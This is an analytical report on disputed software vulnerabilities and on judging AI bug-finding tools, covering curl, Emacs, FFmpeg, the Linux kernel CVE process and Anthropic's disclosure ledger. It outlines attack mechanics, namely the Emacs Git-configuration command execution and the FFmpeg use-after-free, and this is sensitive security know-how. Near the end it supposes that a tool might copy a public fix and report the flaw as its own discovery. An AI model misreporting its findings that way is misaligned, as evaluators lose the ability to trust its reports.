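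A finder can also request a CVE directly from MITRE. MITRE accepts such requests if the supplier is unwilling to make one or the finder cannot reach the supplier, provided that MITRE considers the claim unique and valid. An OpenVPN developer, replying to bagder, said reporters had used this route to get CVEs for reports that OpenVPN had rejected. One report concerned a user who opened a management interface, which is off by default, to the internet without requiring a password. Under the current CVE rules, CNAs should not treat a well-documented change of this kind, made by an authorised user, as a vulnerability.

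curl had its own experience of this before it became a CNA. In 2023 CVE-2020-19909 appeared in the catalogue for an integer overflow in the option that sets how long curl waits before it retries a transfer. An absurdly large value made curl wait for the wrong length of time. The developers had fixed this as an ordinary bug in 2019, but the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.8 out of 10. After Stenberg protested, the database lowered the score to 3.3 and the record gained the disputed tag. The record was never withdrawn.

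The developers of SQLite, a database built into most phones and browsers, have published a general objection to the CVEs filed against it. They argue that most of these flaws require an attacker who can already run arbitrary database commands or make a program open a malicious database file, and that few applications allow either. That is a fair description of most applications, but Chrome let websites run SQLite commands for years, so a web page could reach some of those flaws.

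Maintainers can also be wrong about how people use their code. The npm package "ip" helps JavaScript programs handle network addresses, and CVE-2023-42282 concerns its functions for telling private addresses from public ones. According to JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026), a researcher reported that these functions could misclassify addresses, and the CVE was rated critical. The maintainer called the security impact "rather dubious", arguing that addresses usually come from the operating system and that programs would seldom pass untrusted input to these functions. The maintainer archived the project and asked for the CVE to be marked as disputed.

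Other developers then described programs that the bug would expose. For example, a web service that fetches pages for its users may rely on such a check to block requests to machines on its internal network. If the check mistakes a private address for a public one, a stranger can reach those machines. The maintainer may have been right that "critical" was too high a rating for most programs, but wrong that the danger was only theoretical.

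### An AI finding that Emacs declined

A March 2026 dispute involves a finding that definitely came from an AI system. Nguyen (2026), in *vim vs emacs vs Claude*, describes asking Claude to look for flaws in the text editors Vim and GNU Emacs. For each editor, Claude found a way to run an attacker's commands when a user opens a file.

The Emacs attack uses Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code. When a user opens a file, Emacs checks whether it belongs to a Git project and, if so, runs Git to get the file's status. Git first reads the project's configuration file, which can name a helper program for Git to run. An attacker can therefore send an archive with an ordinary text file and a hidden Git folder whose configuration names a malicious program. When the victim unpacks the archive and opens the text file, Emacs runs Git, which runs the malicious program with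 the victim's privileges.

Nguyen tested this on the then-current Emacs release and the development version. It worked with the default settings and without any warning. Nguyen published an archive that demonstrates it harmlessly and a one-line fix that makes Emacs turn off the helper setting whenever it calls Git.

Vim's maintainers released a fix the day after they received their report. The Emacs maintainers declined their report within two days, saying the problem belonged to Git. According to a press article carried by longform.social, Vim's flaw had a CVE with a score of 9.2, while the Emacs flaw had no CVE at the time.

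Other developers whose programs run Git have treated the same setting as their own responsibility. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-44465*, the code editor Zed ran an attacker's commands when someone opened a folder with a malicious Git configuration, even in its "untrusted" mode. Zed's developers fixed the flaw. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-19592* describes a similar one in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Zed's case was easier to judge because its untrusted mode is an explicit promise of some protection. Emacs comes with no such promise, but most people would expect to read a plain text file without running a stranger's program.

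Under the CVE rules, when products are vulnerable because they use a feature of another product, each gets its own CVE if there is a secure way to use that feature, and they all share one if there isn't. Nguyen's fix blocked the attack, which suggests that a secure way exists and that the flaw is in Emacs. The maintainers could answer that Git has other risky settings, and that one repair in Git would be better than separate repairs in every program that calls it. That is a good argument about where to fix the problem, but Emacs users would remain vulnerable until Git was fixed.

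On this evidence, the refusal looks more like a false rejection than a mistake by the AI. However, Claude showed that a known technique also worked on Emacs, rather than finding a new one. Nguyen cites a 2022 advisory that had already described attacks on other programming tools through the same Git setting.

### Who should have the last word

Maintainers are better placed to know what their software is for. They wrote the documentation, and they can often see at once that a report depends on something no sensible program would do. They also deal with the consequences of a bad CVE. According to JFrog, security scanners pick up a new record and show thousands of developers a red warning, and those developers then press the maintainer for a fix, even if the maintainer disputes the flaw. Johansson blames part of the problem on people who report normal bugs as vulnerabilities to get a CVE for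 their CV. OpenVPN tries to discourage this by leaving reporters' names out of its CVE records.

Vulnerability reporters answer that projects have reputations to protect. Johansson, who speaks for a project that received dubious CVEs, accepts that some vendors dispute records just to protect their brand. According to The Record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has similarly said that software companies may minimise disclosure to avoid economic or reputational harm. CISA was then arguing against privatising the CVE Program, so it had a reason to stress the companies' conflict of interest.

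This suspicion doesn't fit the curl case very well. Curl 8.21.0, the first release after the long correspondence over the ruling, came with eighteen published vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Maintainers trying to hide flaws would be unlikely to publish those eighteen while disputing one that needs an illegal hostname.

The reporters' other argument, that maintainers cannot see how everyone uses their code, is stronger. Stenberg admits this about curl, and the "ip" case shows what can result. The argument applies most to libraries, which thousands of unknown programs may call in unexpected ways.

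Maintainers should probably decide first, as they do under the CVE rules, and be required to give reasons that an outsider can test. Appeals are a useful but slow check on their decisions. Few reporters will spend four months appealing over a minor flaw, so a refusal that nobody appealed may still be wrong.

### What a working attack can settle

The most persuasive evidence is usually a working attack on the default configuration that requires no special access beforehand, because it shows that the behaviour occurs under realistic conditions. The evidence needed differs from case to case, though. If the maintainers say that the conditions never arise, a reporter can respond with a real program in which they do.

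| Case | The maintainers' objection | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| curl, leading dot | The attack needs a privileged local attacker | A network that looks up dotted names without DNS, and an attack on it from outside |
| Kamailio | The reports make no sense | Configuration files that developers can download, and a crash they can reproduce |
| npm "ip" | Programs rarely pass a stranger's input to the check | A widely used program that does |
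| GNU Emacs | The fault is in Git | Proof that Emacs can call Git safely, which Nguyen's fix largely provides |

If researchers searched the public code that calls curl and found no program that could resolve a dotted name, that would strengthen curl's case, though they could not check private software.

Some disagreements would remain under any test. The CVE Program's definition covers weaknesses that someone "can" exploit but sets no minimum probability, so two people may agree on every condition of the leading-dot attack and still disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. They may also agree on every step of the Emacs attack but disagree about which project should prevent it. An evaluator scoring an AI system can record these as correct findings with a disputed classification, and call a report wrong only when the system misunderstood what the software does or guarantees, as in curl's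 false positives.

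## FFmpeg: a fix merged under protest

The Emacs maintainers refused a report and left their code alone, but the developers of FFmpeg fixed a flaw in August 2025 on the day that Google's Big Sleep reported it. Ten weeks later, the project's X account called the report "CVE slop". FFmpeg is a set of tools and libraries for playing and converting video and sound. Rudra notes in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (2025) that Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the media player VLC all use it, and that volunteers write nearly all of it.

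Evaluators often treat a merged fix as proof that the defect existed, that the maintainers considered it a security risk, and that users were exposed. Here the defect did exist, but FFmpeg's maintainers gave mixed signals about the risk. Probably very few users were exposed, for a reason that the public argument largely missed.

### Reading from memory that was already free

The flaw was in FFmpeg's decoder for Smush, a video format that LucasArts used in 1990s games such as *Rebel Assault II* (1995). The first *Rebel Assault* often stored a picture, such as the cockpit view, and replayed it later. In March 2025, Lauss posted a patch (*avcodec/sanm*, 2025) that made FFmpeg do the same by saving the picture's undecoded data in a buffer and decoding it when the video needed it again.

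GCVE (2025), a copy of the CVE record, explains how a malicious file could make this go wrong:

1. The file marks a picture for storage but gives it an invalid size. The decoder doesn't draw the picture, but it also reports no error, so the raw data still goes into the storage buffer.
2. The file then calls for the stored picture. The decoder shifts the picture's position, starts reading the stored data and, for the first time, settles the dimensions of the video.
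3. The decoder sets up its buffers for those dimensions. This can free the storage buffer while the decoder is still reading from it.
4. The decoder keeps reading at the old address. When it finishes, it restores the picture's original position by writing four bytes there.

This is a use-after-free, the same kind of flaw as the first one Claude found in Firefox. The four bytes may overwrite the program's records of which memory is in use, and attackers can sometimes use such damage to take control of a program. This flaw would have given them little control. The program requests no new memory between freeing the buffer and reading it, so the read probably returns the old data. The write is small and always lands in the same place within the freed buffer. Google still scored the flaw 8.7 out of 10, or High.

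### From report to "CVE slop"

FFmpeg's developers were already busy with security reports. On 8 August, Michael Niedermayer, who was preparing version 8.0, told colleagues that 17 vulnerabilities found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, were still open. He added that "fully AI" reports from Big Sleep were now arriving too, and that the stream of security issues was one reason 8.0 was delayed (Niedermayer, 2025, *fuzzer and security issues*). On 20 August, he planned to release it in the next 24 to 48 hours (Niedermayer, 2025, *FFmpeg 8.0 Release*).

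Google's report is dated 21 August, according to a Hacker News discussion copied by frontpage. That evening Niedermayer (2025), in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack (PR #20306)*, publicly posted patches that removed the pointers into freed memory. Manuel Lauss, who had written the faulty code, replaced one of the patches with a broader fix. Lauss's *avcodec/sanm* fix (2025) went into the main code with Niedermayer's remaining patches, less than four and a half hours after Niedermayer wrote the first one. FFmpeg 8.0 came out the next day, as Nestor (2025) reported in *FFmpeg 8.0 "Huffman" Released with AV1 Vulkan Encoder, VVC VA-API Decoding*.

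Google published the CVE record on 6 October, and FFmpeg then complained publicly. In a 17 October post reproduced by TechSpot, the project's account wrote that FFmpeg takes security extremely seriously but that volunteers write the fixes. The "CVE slop" post followed on 31 October. In another post, the account asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to use AI to look for flaws in hobby code and then expect volunteers to fix them.

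Rudra and TechSpot report that the use-after-free affected only the first frames of *Rebel Assault II*. They seem to have confused it with an unrelated patch that FFmpeg's account had advertised the day before the "CVE slop" post. The decoder's change history, in remotebranch.eu's *Commit graph*, shows that this patch added a slight blur that appears in 10 to 20 frames of some of the game's videos. An attacker would in any case make a new file, so it hardly matters how few of the game's scenes use the faulty code.

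### The defect was real

The best evidence for the defect is Niedermayer's commit message, which explains how the decoder could reallocate a buffer while other code was still reading from it, and names test files from Big Sleep that the change fixes. Lauss, who knew the replay code best, then rewrote part of it. Google had not supplied a patch for either developer to accept.

The report was also good. One reader in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that it contained a detailed analysis and exact instructions for reproducing the bug. Another, who helps maintain a different open-source project, had called it worthless but withdrew the criticism after learning what it contained. At curl, "AI slop" meant reports with no substance, but FFmpeg's account used "slop" for an accurate report of a bug it considered unimportant.

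A merge without such an explanation would be weaker evidence. A tally of accepted fixes would include two others to the same decoder, both of which caused playback problems. On 13 August Niedermayer merged a check against an out-of-bounds read that OSS-Fuzz had reported, and noted that the problem "did oddly enough, not replicate". The check damaged playback of videos from another game, *Mysteries of the Sith*, and Lauss loosened it in October. Niedermayer added a different check on 17 August, and Lauss later removed it because it broke valid *Rebel Assault* videos.

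### Whether FFmpeg saw a security risk

Two weeks before this report arrived, Niedermayer had described Big Sleep's reports as part of a stream of security issues. The commit messages of 21 August credit Big Sleep and mention writes into freed memory, but they don't give a severity or describe the bug as a vulnerability. Niedermayer also fixed it in public, without an embargo. An embargo mainly protects people who use released versions, and FFmpeg 8.0 was not out yet, so the public fix doesn't necessarily suggest an ordinary bug the way it might at another project.

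FFmpeg's account was mostly complaining about who has to do the work, though its "CVE slop" post sounds like a refusal to treat the bug as a vulnerability. When someone asked whether a file disguised as an ordinary video could exploit the bug, the account didn't answer and instead asked whether volunteers should have to fix Google's AI-generated bug reports.

The account may not represent the views of all FFmpeg developers, either. Kostya Shishkov, a former FFmpeg developer, also finds security reporters annoying, but in *FFpropaganda*, on codecs.multimedia.cx, he rejects the account's story about why a leading engineer left the project. An evaluator would therefore be guessing if they read the merge as confirmation of a vulnerability or the account's post as a rejection.

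### Whether users were exposed

Several people in the argument said that normal copies of FFmpeg don't include the Smush decoder, but others checked the Ubuntu and Debian versions and found it enabled in both. An attacker could also reach it easily, because FFmpeg can recognise a format from a file's contents, so the malicious file could be called movie.mp4. According to GCVE, the bug could occur while FFmpeg was only checking whether a file was in the Smush format. A website can reduce the danger by running FFmpeg in a sandbox or leaving out old decoders, but few people do that on their own computers.

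However, those readers had checked for the decoder, which is much older than the flaw. Debian's *CVE-2025-59734* traces the faulty code to the development of version 8.0 and lists none of Debian's packages as affected. Lauss's patch of March 2025 supports that dating, because it created the function named in the CVE record's title. The developers removed the flaw one day before they released 8.0, so only people who ran FFmpeg's development code were at risk, for about five months at most.

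The CVE record, however, lists versions from 7.1.1 up to 8.0 as affected. Ubuntu left most of its older releases unpatched, and its *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) gives the reason as "changes too intrusive", which suggests that they contained the flaw but that fixing it would be too disruptive. Roy (2025) opened a high-priority ticket, *CVE-2025-59734 ffmpeg*, less than three hours after Google published the record. The ticket was for the FFmpeg package in EPEL 9, a collection of extra software for Red Hat's version of Linux. If Debian is right, there was probably nothing to fix in either Ubuntu's older releases or the EPEL 9 package.

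Big Sleep still deserves credit for finding the flaw before FFmpeg 8.0 came out, since everyone who installed that version would otherwise probably have received it. Some of AISLE's OpenSSL findings were useful in the same way. By contrast, Debian's *CVE-2025-59731* concerns another FFmpeg flaw from Google's issue tracker that users were already exposed to, because it had been in the code since version 4.4. Debian issued two security advisories for it.

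### Why developers fix what they think trivial

Readers of Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* (2025) asked why FFmpeg's developers hadn't marked the bug "won't fix" if they considered it unimportant.

Google's disclosure policy puts some pressure on maintainers. As Rudra describes it, Google announces that it has found a vulnerability within a week of reporting it, and a 90-day countdown to disclosure runs whether or not a patch exists. The policy probably had little influence on a fix that took one evening. The approaching release explains the fix better, because Niedermayer would otherwise have had to delay 8.0 again or ship it with a known memory error.

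An open CVE record can also lead companies to stop using a project. One Slashdot reader works at a large software company that audits its products several times a year. Its developers must deal with any open CVE in a component within a fixed time, from a few days for critical flaws to about half a year for the mildest. If no fix arrives in time, the company may drop the component.

As at OpenSSL, fixing a bug can take less work than refusing to fix it. Niedermayer's main change added six lines and removed one. Refusing would have left the bug for the next person with an AI tool to report.

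Maintainers also fix bugs out of pride in their work. FFmpeg aims to play every video file ever made, and Lauss was willing to write code for a faint blur in a few frames of a 30-year-old game. Someone who cares that much about the decoder is unlikely to leave a known memory error in it, even if no attacker would ever use it.

These reasons apply to harmless bugs almost as much as to dangerous ones, so a fix is weak evidence that a bug was dangerous. Suppose a tool finds 100 vulnerabilities and 100 harmless bugs, and the maintainers fix 95 of the vulnerabilities and 85 of the harmless bugs. Vulnerabilities then make up 95 of the 180 fixes, or 53 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of the original findings. At a project such as curl, which fixes every bug it knows about, the share would stay at 50 per cent.

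### The case for publishing minor flaws

Google does not appear to have answered the "CVE slop" post directly. According to TechSpot, Google defends its disclosure policy in general by arguing that early publication speeds up fixes and makes software makers more accountable. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard also defended publishing, arguing that information about vulnerabilities serves the public even if it temporarily gives maintainers more work.

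Commenters in a second Hacker News discussion, copied by frontpage, argued that if an AI system can find a flaw, criminals probably can too. They added that users who know about the flaw can switch off the decoder without waiting for FFmpeg, and that a bug report doesn't oblige a volunteer to act. A reader quoted by hackernews4u said the format's obscurity is no protection, because the attacker chooses which format to send. For example, as someone noted in the first discussion, the FORCEDENTRY attack on iPhones used Apple's parser for JBIG2, an old image format that hardly anyone sent in messages.

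FFmpeg's defenders replied that Google earns billions from products that use FFmpeg and could have sent a patch with the report. Google has long sent FFmpeg bugs found by machines. Google (2014) describes two years of fuzzing the project and dates the first resulting fix, also by Niedermayer, to January 2012. But Niedermayer's August message suggests that reports were now arriving faster, and the number of volunteers doesn't grow just because Google's tools improve.

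The two sides are mostly arguing about different things. Google's defenders are right that the flaw was real and worth knowing about. FFmpeg's complaint is about who should pay for the repair. It would be just as reasonable if every report from Big Sleep were correct, so it is poor evidence that Google's tool is inaccurate.

### libxml2 stops giving security verdicts

FFmpeg's verdict on security was unclear. Nick Wellnhofer, the maintainer of libxml2, a library for reading XML files that all major browsers use, stopped giving such verdicts in 2025. Wellnhofer decided to treat security reports as ordinary bugs, with no embargo or special priority, and later resigned. Slashdot reports that the resignation was because the unpaid work of handling such reports was unsustainable.

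A fix made under this policy looks like one that curl has labelled "just a bug", but curl uses that label after deciding that a bug is not a security problem, and libxml2's maintainer had not judged either way. If an AI system found ten serious flaws in libxml2, all ten could be fixed without any being confirmed as a vulnerability. The Linux kernel project causes the opposite problem by giving CVE numbers to almost any fix.

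Evaluators should therefore exclude libxml2 when calculating the share of a tool's findings that maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities, but they can still count its fixes as evidence of real defects. They should also separate these reports from ones that nobody answered, perhaps because the maintainers were overloaded.

### What to record besides "fixed"

A few extra details would make a merged fix much more informative. The table shows what they would be for Big Sleep's finding.

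| Detail | FFmpeg entry | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainers' words, with the speaker and date | Niedermayer, 21 August: writes into freed memory. FFmpeg's account, 31 October: "CVE slop" | Reading a merge as agreement about security, or a later complaint as a rejection |
| The severity, and who chose it | High, from Google. None in FFmpeg's commit messages | Presenting the finder's rating as the maintainers' |
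| Any advisory or CVE record, and who published it | A CVE record from Google that refers only to Google's own report | Counting a CVE as the project's confirmation |
| The versions that contained the flaw | Development code only, by Debian's analysis | Assuming that everyone with an older version was exposed |

Google found this flaw, assigned its CVE number and chose its severity score, so the CVE record contains no independent judgement. If the maintainers never rated its severity, the evaluator should leave that entry blank instead of copying the finder's rating.

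## The Linux kernel: almost any accepted fix can receive a CVE

The Linux kernel's developers have issued CVEs for their own code since 2024, whereas Google issued the FFmpeg CVE. But the kernel developers' threshold for issuing one is very low, so a kernel CVE is much weaker evidence of a vulnerability than one from curl or OpenSSL.

### How a kernel fix gets its number

Kernel developers copy important fixes from the main development version into the stable trees, the versions meant for everyday use. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, a CVE team checks these changes for potential security issues, assigns each issue a CVE number and announces it on a public mailing list. The team normally assigns a number only after a fix has reached a stable tree, but someone who needs one earlier can ask for it.

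The kernel's CVE team says its bar is low because the kernel sits beneath every other program on the machine. Almost any kernel bug might therefore help an attacker, and the people fixing a bug often can't tell whether it would. Team members call themselves "overly cautious" and assign a CVE number to any bugfix that they identify. They don't judge whether a flaw matters to a particular system, and they ask users not to contact them with that question. Only the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel may dispute a CVE assignment.

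A separate security team handles private vulnerability reports and assigns no CVEs. A fix can therefore receive a CVE even if nobody reported the bug as a vulnerability.

curl's maintainers debated whether the leading-dot hostname deserved a CVE. A kernel fix of similar weight could get a number without anyone asking whether the attack was plausible. The difference could be large for an AI tool's record. curl confirmed only five of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings as vulnerabilities. By the kernel team's standard, all 41 real problems among them might have received CVEs, for a success rate of 91 per cent instead of 11.

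Not every kernel fix gets a number, though. The *KNighter* paper counted fewer CVEs than fixed bugs.

### CVEs for bugs outside the threat model

The kernel's security team is much more selective than the CVE team. It wants private reports only of urgent bugs that attackers can easily exploit and that threaten many users. The kernel's threat model, which Tarreau (2026) proposed in *Documentation*, also excludes whole classes of problems, though the CVE team still assigns CVEs to some of them.

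Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel developer at the Linux distributor CIQ, briefly describes hundreds of kernel CVEs in *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026). The table lists four of them with the exclusion that seems to apply to each.

| CVE | What the bug does or needs | Exclusion in the threat model |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-53327 | Needs a debugging option that production systems leave off | Features meant for development |
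| CVE-2026-53334 | Needs the administrator to change a setting while memory is running out | Anything the administrator does |
| CVE-2026-53349 | Needs permission to load code into the kernel | Actions by users who already have the necessary privileges |
| CVE-2026-53330 | Reads one byte past a buffer in a display driver | Small leaks that the attacker cannot choose |

The last of these closely resembles the invented parser that read one byte too far. Under the kernel's documents, an AI company whose tool reported it could list a kernel CVE among its results, while the kernel's security team would probably have called it a regular bug.

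Alsawaf was responding to the 432 CVEs that the kernel project had published in about 31 hours on 19 and 20 July 2026. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable trees, explained in a reply signed Greg KH (2026) that the CVEs had waited weeks for review because of conferences and holidays, and that he had found time that weekend to catch up.

To find out which mattered, Alsawaf had several of Anthropic's Claude models examine all 481 kernel CVEs published since 1 July. A cheap model set aside 214 after a quick look. Reading the fixes eliminated 204 more, and a stronger model's analysis of the source code eliminated another 36. The model then tried to refute each remaining finding, which left nine. The work cost about $192. Alsawaf concluded that none of the 481 was an emergency for the whole industry, although some were urgent for particular systems, such as servers that run strangers'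 virtual machines on certain AMD processors.

By this estimate, about 2 per cent of the CVEs (nine of 481) were urgent, but the share that were vulnerabilities could be much higher. The other 472 include memory errors that Alsawaf describes as real and reachable on a default system. The models also dismissed some CVEs partly because developers had already fixed them, which is true of nearly every kernel CVE because the number is normally assigned after the fix.

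Greg KH also says that comparing the files each fix changes with the files a normal system uses leaves about 10 per cent of the CVEs to consider. This figure measures how much of the kernel one machine runs, so the CVEs it leaves out can still include serious vulnerabilities, such as a flaw in a driver for hardware that someone else uses.

Some people think the practice makes the numbers useless. In the same discussion, Peter Gutmann asked whether the practice was part of a "malicious compliance" approach (quoted in Meissner, 2026). Kroah-Hartman sees the high count as responsible reporting, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026). The kernel had 2,308 CVEs in the first half of 2026, more than any other supplier.

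A Russian news report, *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), says that Linux releases from 6.9 to 6.19 fixed about 500 CVEs each on average, while Linux 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. It also lists four CVEs in an Intel graphics driver whose records credit AI-assisted analysis and note that Intel's product security staff confirmed the results. Those records are better evidence than most because they name who checked the finding.

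### The ksmbd flaw, from report to CVE

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a flaw in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. He describes the search in detail in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025).

Heelan had already found one ksmbd flaw by hand and wanted to see whether o3 could find it too. He gave the model the relevant code and a short description of ksmbd and its threat model, and told it to look for use-after-free errors. It had no tools, so it could not run code. It found the known flaw in 8 of 100 runs when given about 3,300 lines of code, but in only 1 of 100 when given about 12,000. Among the other reports from the 12,000-line runs, Heelan noticed a flaw that was new to him.

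When a client logs in to ksmbd, the server creates a session with a record of the user. A client may attach a second connection to the same session. If the first connection logged off, ksmbd waited for that connection's requests to finish and then freed the user record. It did not wait for the second connection, which might still be writing a file and reading the freed record. This could cause a crash or, in the worst case, let an attacker run code inside the kernel.

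The developers fixed the flaw, and the kernel's CVE team published CVE-2025-37899 on 20 May, two days before Heelan's post. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-37899* links to three fixes in the stable trees.

The fix is good evidence that the defect was real. In the CVE description, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the second connection is still joining the session when the logoff happens, whereas in o3's example it had already joined and was handling a request. This difference suggests that whoever wrote the description worked through the fault instead of just copying the model's report.

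The CVE number adds little to this, because the team might well have assigned one even if it doubted that anyone could exploit the flaw. The description doesn't mention what an attacker could gain. The best reason to call the flaw a vulnerability is that it might let a network client corrupt the kernel's memory or crash the machine, which ordinary users must not be able to do under the threat model. Heelan had also exploited shared sessions in an earlier ksmbd flaw, so the evidence of danger went beyond o3's speculation. However, the post does not include a crash or a working attack for the new flaw.

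The severity is less certain. BellSoft's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 7.8 out of 10 and classifies the attack as local, but Heelan calls the flaw remote. The local classification is hard to reconcile with a flaw that needs two connections to a file server. An evaluator who reused the score would also be relying on this doubtful classification.

The maintainers' acceptance also doesn't show how many mistakes o3 made. Heelan estimates that it produced about one useful result for every 50 that were not useful. An expert who already knew ksmbd had to recognise the right one before the maintainers received it.

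o3's report helped Heelan in another way. To fix the flaw found by hand, he had proposed clearing the reference to the user record after freeing it. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record just before the code cleared the reference. If the maintainers had merged the proposed fix on its own, their acceptance would have recorded a vulnerability as fixed when part of it remained.

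### Binder, a serious flaw fixed as an ordinary bug

Before 2024 the kernel's developers mostly avoided CVEs, and a fix could easily reach the code without a security label. One such fix was for Binder, the part of Android's kernel that programs use to exchange messages.

In November 2017 syzbot, an automated system that continuously fuzzes the kernel, reported a use-after-free in Binder to public mailing lists. Developers fixed it in Linux 4.14 and several Android kernels in February 2018. But Stone (2019) recounts that Android never included the fix in its monthly security bulletins, and phones already on sale, including Google's Pixel and Pixel 2, did not get it.

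In late summer 2019 Google received information that the spyware company NSO had an Android exploit for a flaw that Linux had patched without a CVE. Maddie Stone of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, compared the Binder code in the Pixel 2 and the Pixel 3, which was not vulnerable. One change matched every detail Google had received, and its description openly discussed fixing a use-after-free.

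An attacker could use the flaw to take full control of a phone, and Project Zero thought it highly likely that someone was already doing so. Android assigned CVE-2019-2215 and released updates for the affected Pixels from 7 October 2019, about 20 months after the original fix. Android explained that neither syzbot's report nor the Linux patch had highlighted any security implications.

No maintainer had rejected syzbot's report, and the fix arrived within about three months. But the developers handled a serious vulnerability as an ordinary bug, which had the same effect as a false rejection. An evaluator who counted only confirmed vulnerabilities would have given syzbot no credit for finding it.

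In *Bad Binder*, roc (2019), a reader of the news site LWN, argued that developers should treat every use-after-free as a security bug by default. Mozilla's engineers do roughly this when they rate Firefox bugs by the kind of crash. For the same reason, the kernel's CVE team would probably assign a CVE to the Binder fix today. A CVE would have given manufacturers a reason to look at the fix, though it would not have updated anyone's phone.

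This is the strongest argument for assigning CVEs so freely, but the practice has a drawback. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 fixes remove serious vulnerabilities. A team that assigns CVEs to 900 of the fixes might include all 50, but only about 6 per cent of its CVEs would be serious. A stricter team might assign CVEs to 60 fixes and include 40 of the 50. Two thirds of its CVEs would be serious, but ten dangerous flaws would have no CVE. The first team's approach is safer for users, but its CVEs are less useful to an evaluator who wants to know whether an AI tool finds serious flaws.

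Although the Linux kernel team assigns CVEs liberally, the lack of one doesn't show that a fix is unimportant for security. According to the kernel documentation, the team sometimes overlooks fixes, and users should assume that some changes without CVEs matter too.

### From a few reports a week to ten a day

The best public figures on AI reports to the kernel come from Willy Tarreau, who helps handle them. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), he says the security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. The number then rose to about ten a week because of AI slop, and had been five to ten a day since the start of 2026.

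Tarreau added that most of these reports were now correct and that the team had to bring in more maintainers to deal with them. Yet the kernel's reporting guide, which Tarreau also helped write, describes most of the reports the team receives as regular bugs. Both statements can be true if "correct" means that the defect exists. The curl project found the same pattern in OSS-Scanner's reports. Tarreau gives no percentages, so the kernel's rates can't be compared with curl's.

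The guide also rates the quality of AI-assisted reports lower than Tarreau's statement does. It warns that maintainers sometimes have to ignore such reports because they are poor or inaccurate, and that many reports "go to great lengths inventing theoretical consequences". It tells reporters to test the reproducer, the program or steps that trigger the bug, and says people should seriously question a report if the tool can't produce one that works. A finding like o3's, made by reading code alone, would now need more work before it was sent.

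Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, complained in May that AI reports had made the security list "almost entirely unmanageable". In the announcement, reproduced by GamingOnLinux (2026), he blamed enormous duplication, which had people spending their time forwarding reports or replying that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month ago. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), he asked reporters to add real value by understanding the bug and writing a patch.

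By November, fixes may have been starting to catch up with reports. In *Linux 7.4-rc2*, Torvalds (2026) passed on a claim that fixes were arriving faster than new reports in BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel. Most other areas had probably not reached that point. Kroah-Hartman had predicted in July that clearing the backlog would take at least 18 months.

### Why Torvalds wants AI findings in public

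Torvalds argues that a bug found with ordinary AI tools is not secret, because others can find it the same way, and that treating it as secret only makes it harder to fix. In an exchange on 6 May, Tarreau called this "only 99.9% true", because skilled use of a tool or luck might occasionally lead a reporter to something nobody else would find. But the team had recently received up to three reports of the same issue within two days, and Tarreau thought most reporters overestimated how exceptional their work was.

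Tarreau wanted to allow rare exceptions, but the rule that followed tells reporters to treat any bug they found with AI assistance as public, even if they have good reasons to think it isn't.

The developers expanded the rule in November. The fix and a description now go to a public mailing list, while the report and the reproducer go privately to the maintainers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). The public description leaves out how to exploit the bug. This protects users who haven't updated, but it also makes a dangerous fix look more like an ordinary one, as happened with Binder. Distributors who can't see the private report may have to rely on the CVE team to notice that a fix is for a dangerous bug.

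*Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) notes that the team will probably drop a report if the reporter leaves its questions unanswered for more than seven days. The team also won't process reports that don't identify the exact kernel version. An AI company that sends findings in bulk and doesn't answer questions could therefore have many reports dropped, however accurate they were. Evaluators should take this into account when deciding how to count reports that received no verdict.

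### When several tools find the same flaw

Duplicate reports make it harder to prove that a finding was new. If three companies' tools find the same kernel flaw within two days, each company may list it as a discovery, and anyone who adds up their totals will count one flaw three times.

Counting only first reports can also mislead, because the count can reflect when a tool was run rather than what it can find. Suppose two tools find the same 20 flaws, but one company runs its tool a day earlier. That company could get credit for 20 new vulnerabilities, while the other is told that all 20 are already known.

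Public mailing-list archives show when someone first posted a fix, so an outsider can compare that date with the date a company says its tool found the flaw. But the original reports remain private, and the archive may not show who else had sent one. A company can help by publishing a dated fingerprint of its report, which is a short code computed from the text. The code reveals nothing about the flaw, but once the report is public, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the company hasn't changed the text since that date.

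After a fix is public, later reports of the same flaw need more scrutiny, because a tool with internet access might retrieve the fix from the mailing list and then report the flaw as its own discovery in an unpatched copy of the kernel. Evaluators would need to know which version the tool examined, when it ran and whether it could search the web.

A flaw that nobody else reports is easier to accept as new, but it may be weaker evidence of the tool's ability. By Tarreau's reasoning, such a finding is more likely when a skilled person has guided the model. Heelan chose the code, told o3 which kind of error to look for and picked the right report from its output, so Heelan deserves part of the credit for the ksmbd discovery.

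## Anthropic's disclosure ledger: thousands of reports and few verdicts

Anthropic's disclosure ledger is a public list of dated fingerprints for the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. It had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. According to the accompanying dashboard (Anthropic, 2026), the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports and patched 629 of the flaws. The dashboard gives no total for the reports that maintainers refused. EconoTimes was still quoting the November figures at the end of that month, in *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

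Each fingerprint covers a finding's description, its location in the code, the steps to reproduce it and its severity ratings. The date beside the fingerprint is only weak evidence of who found the flaw first, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the fingerprint appeared.
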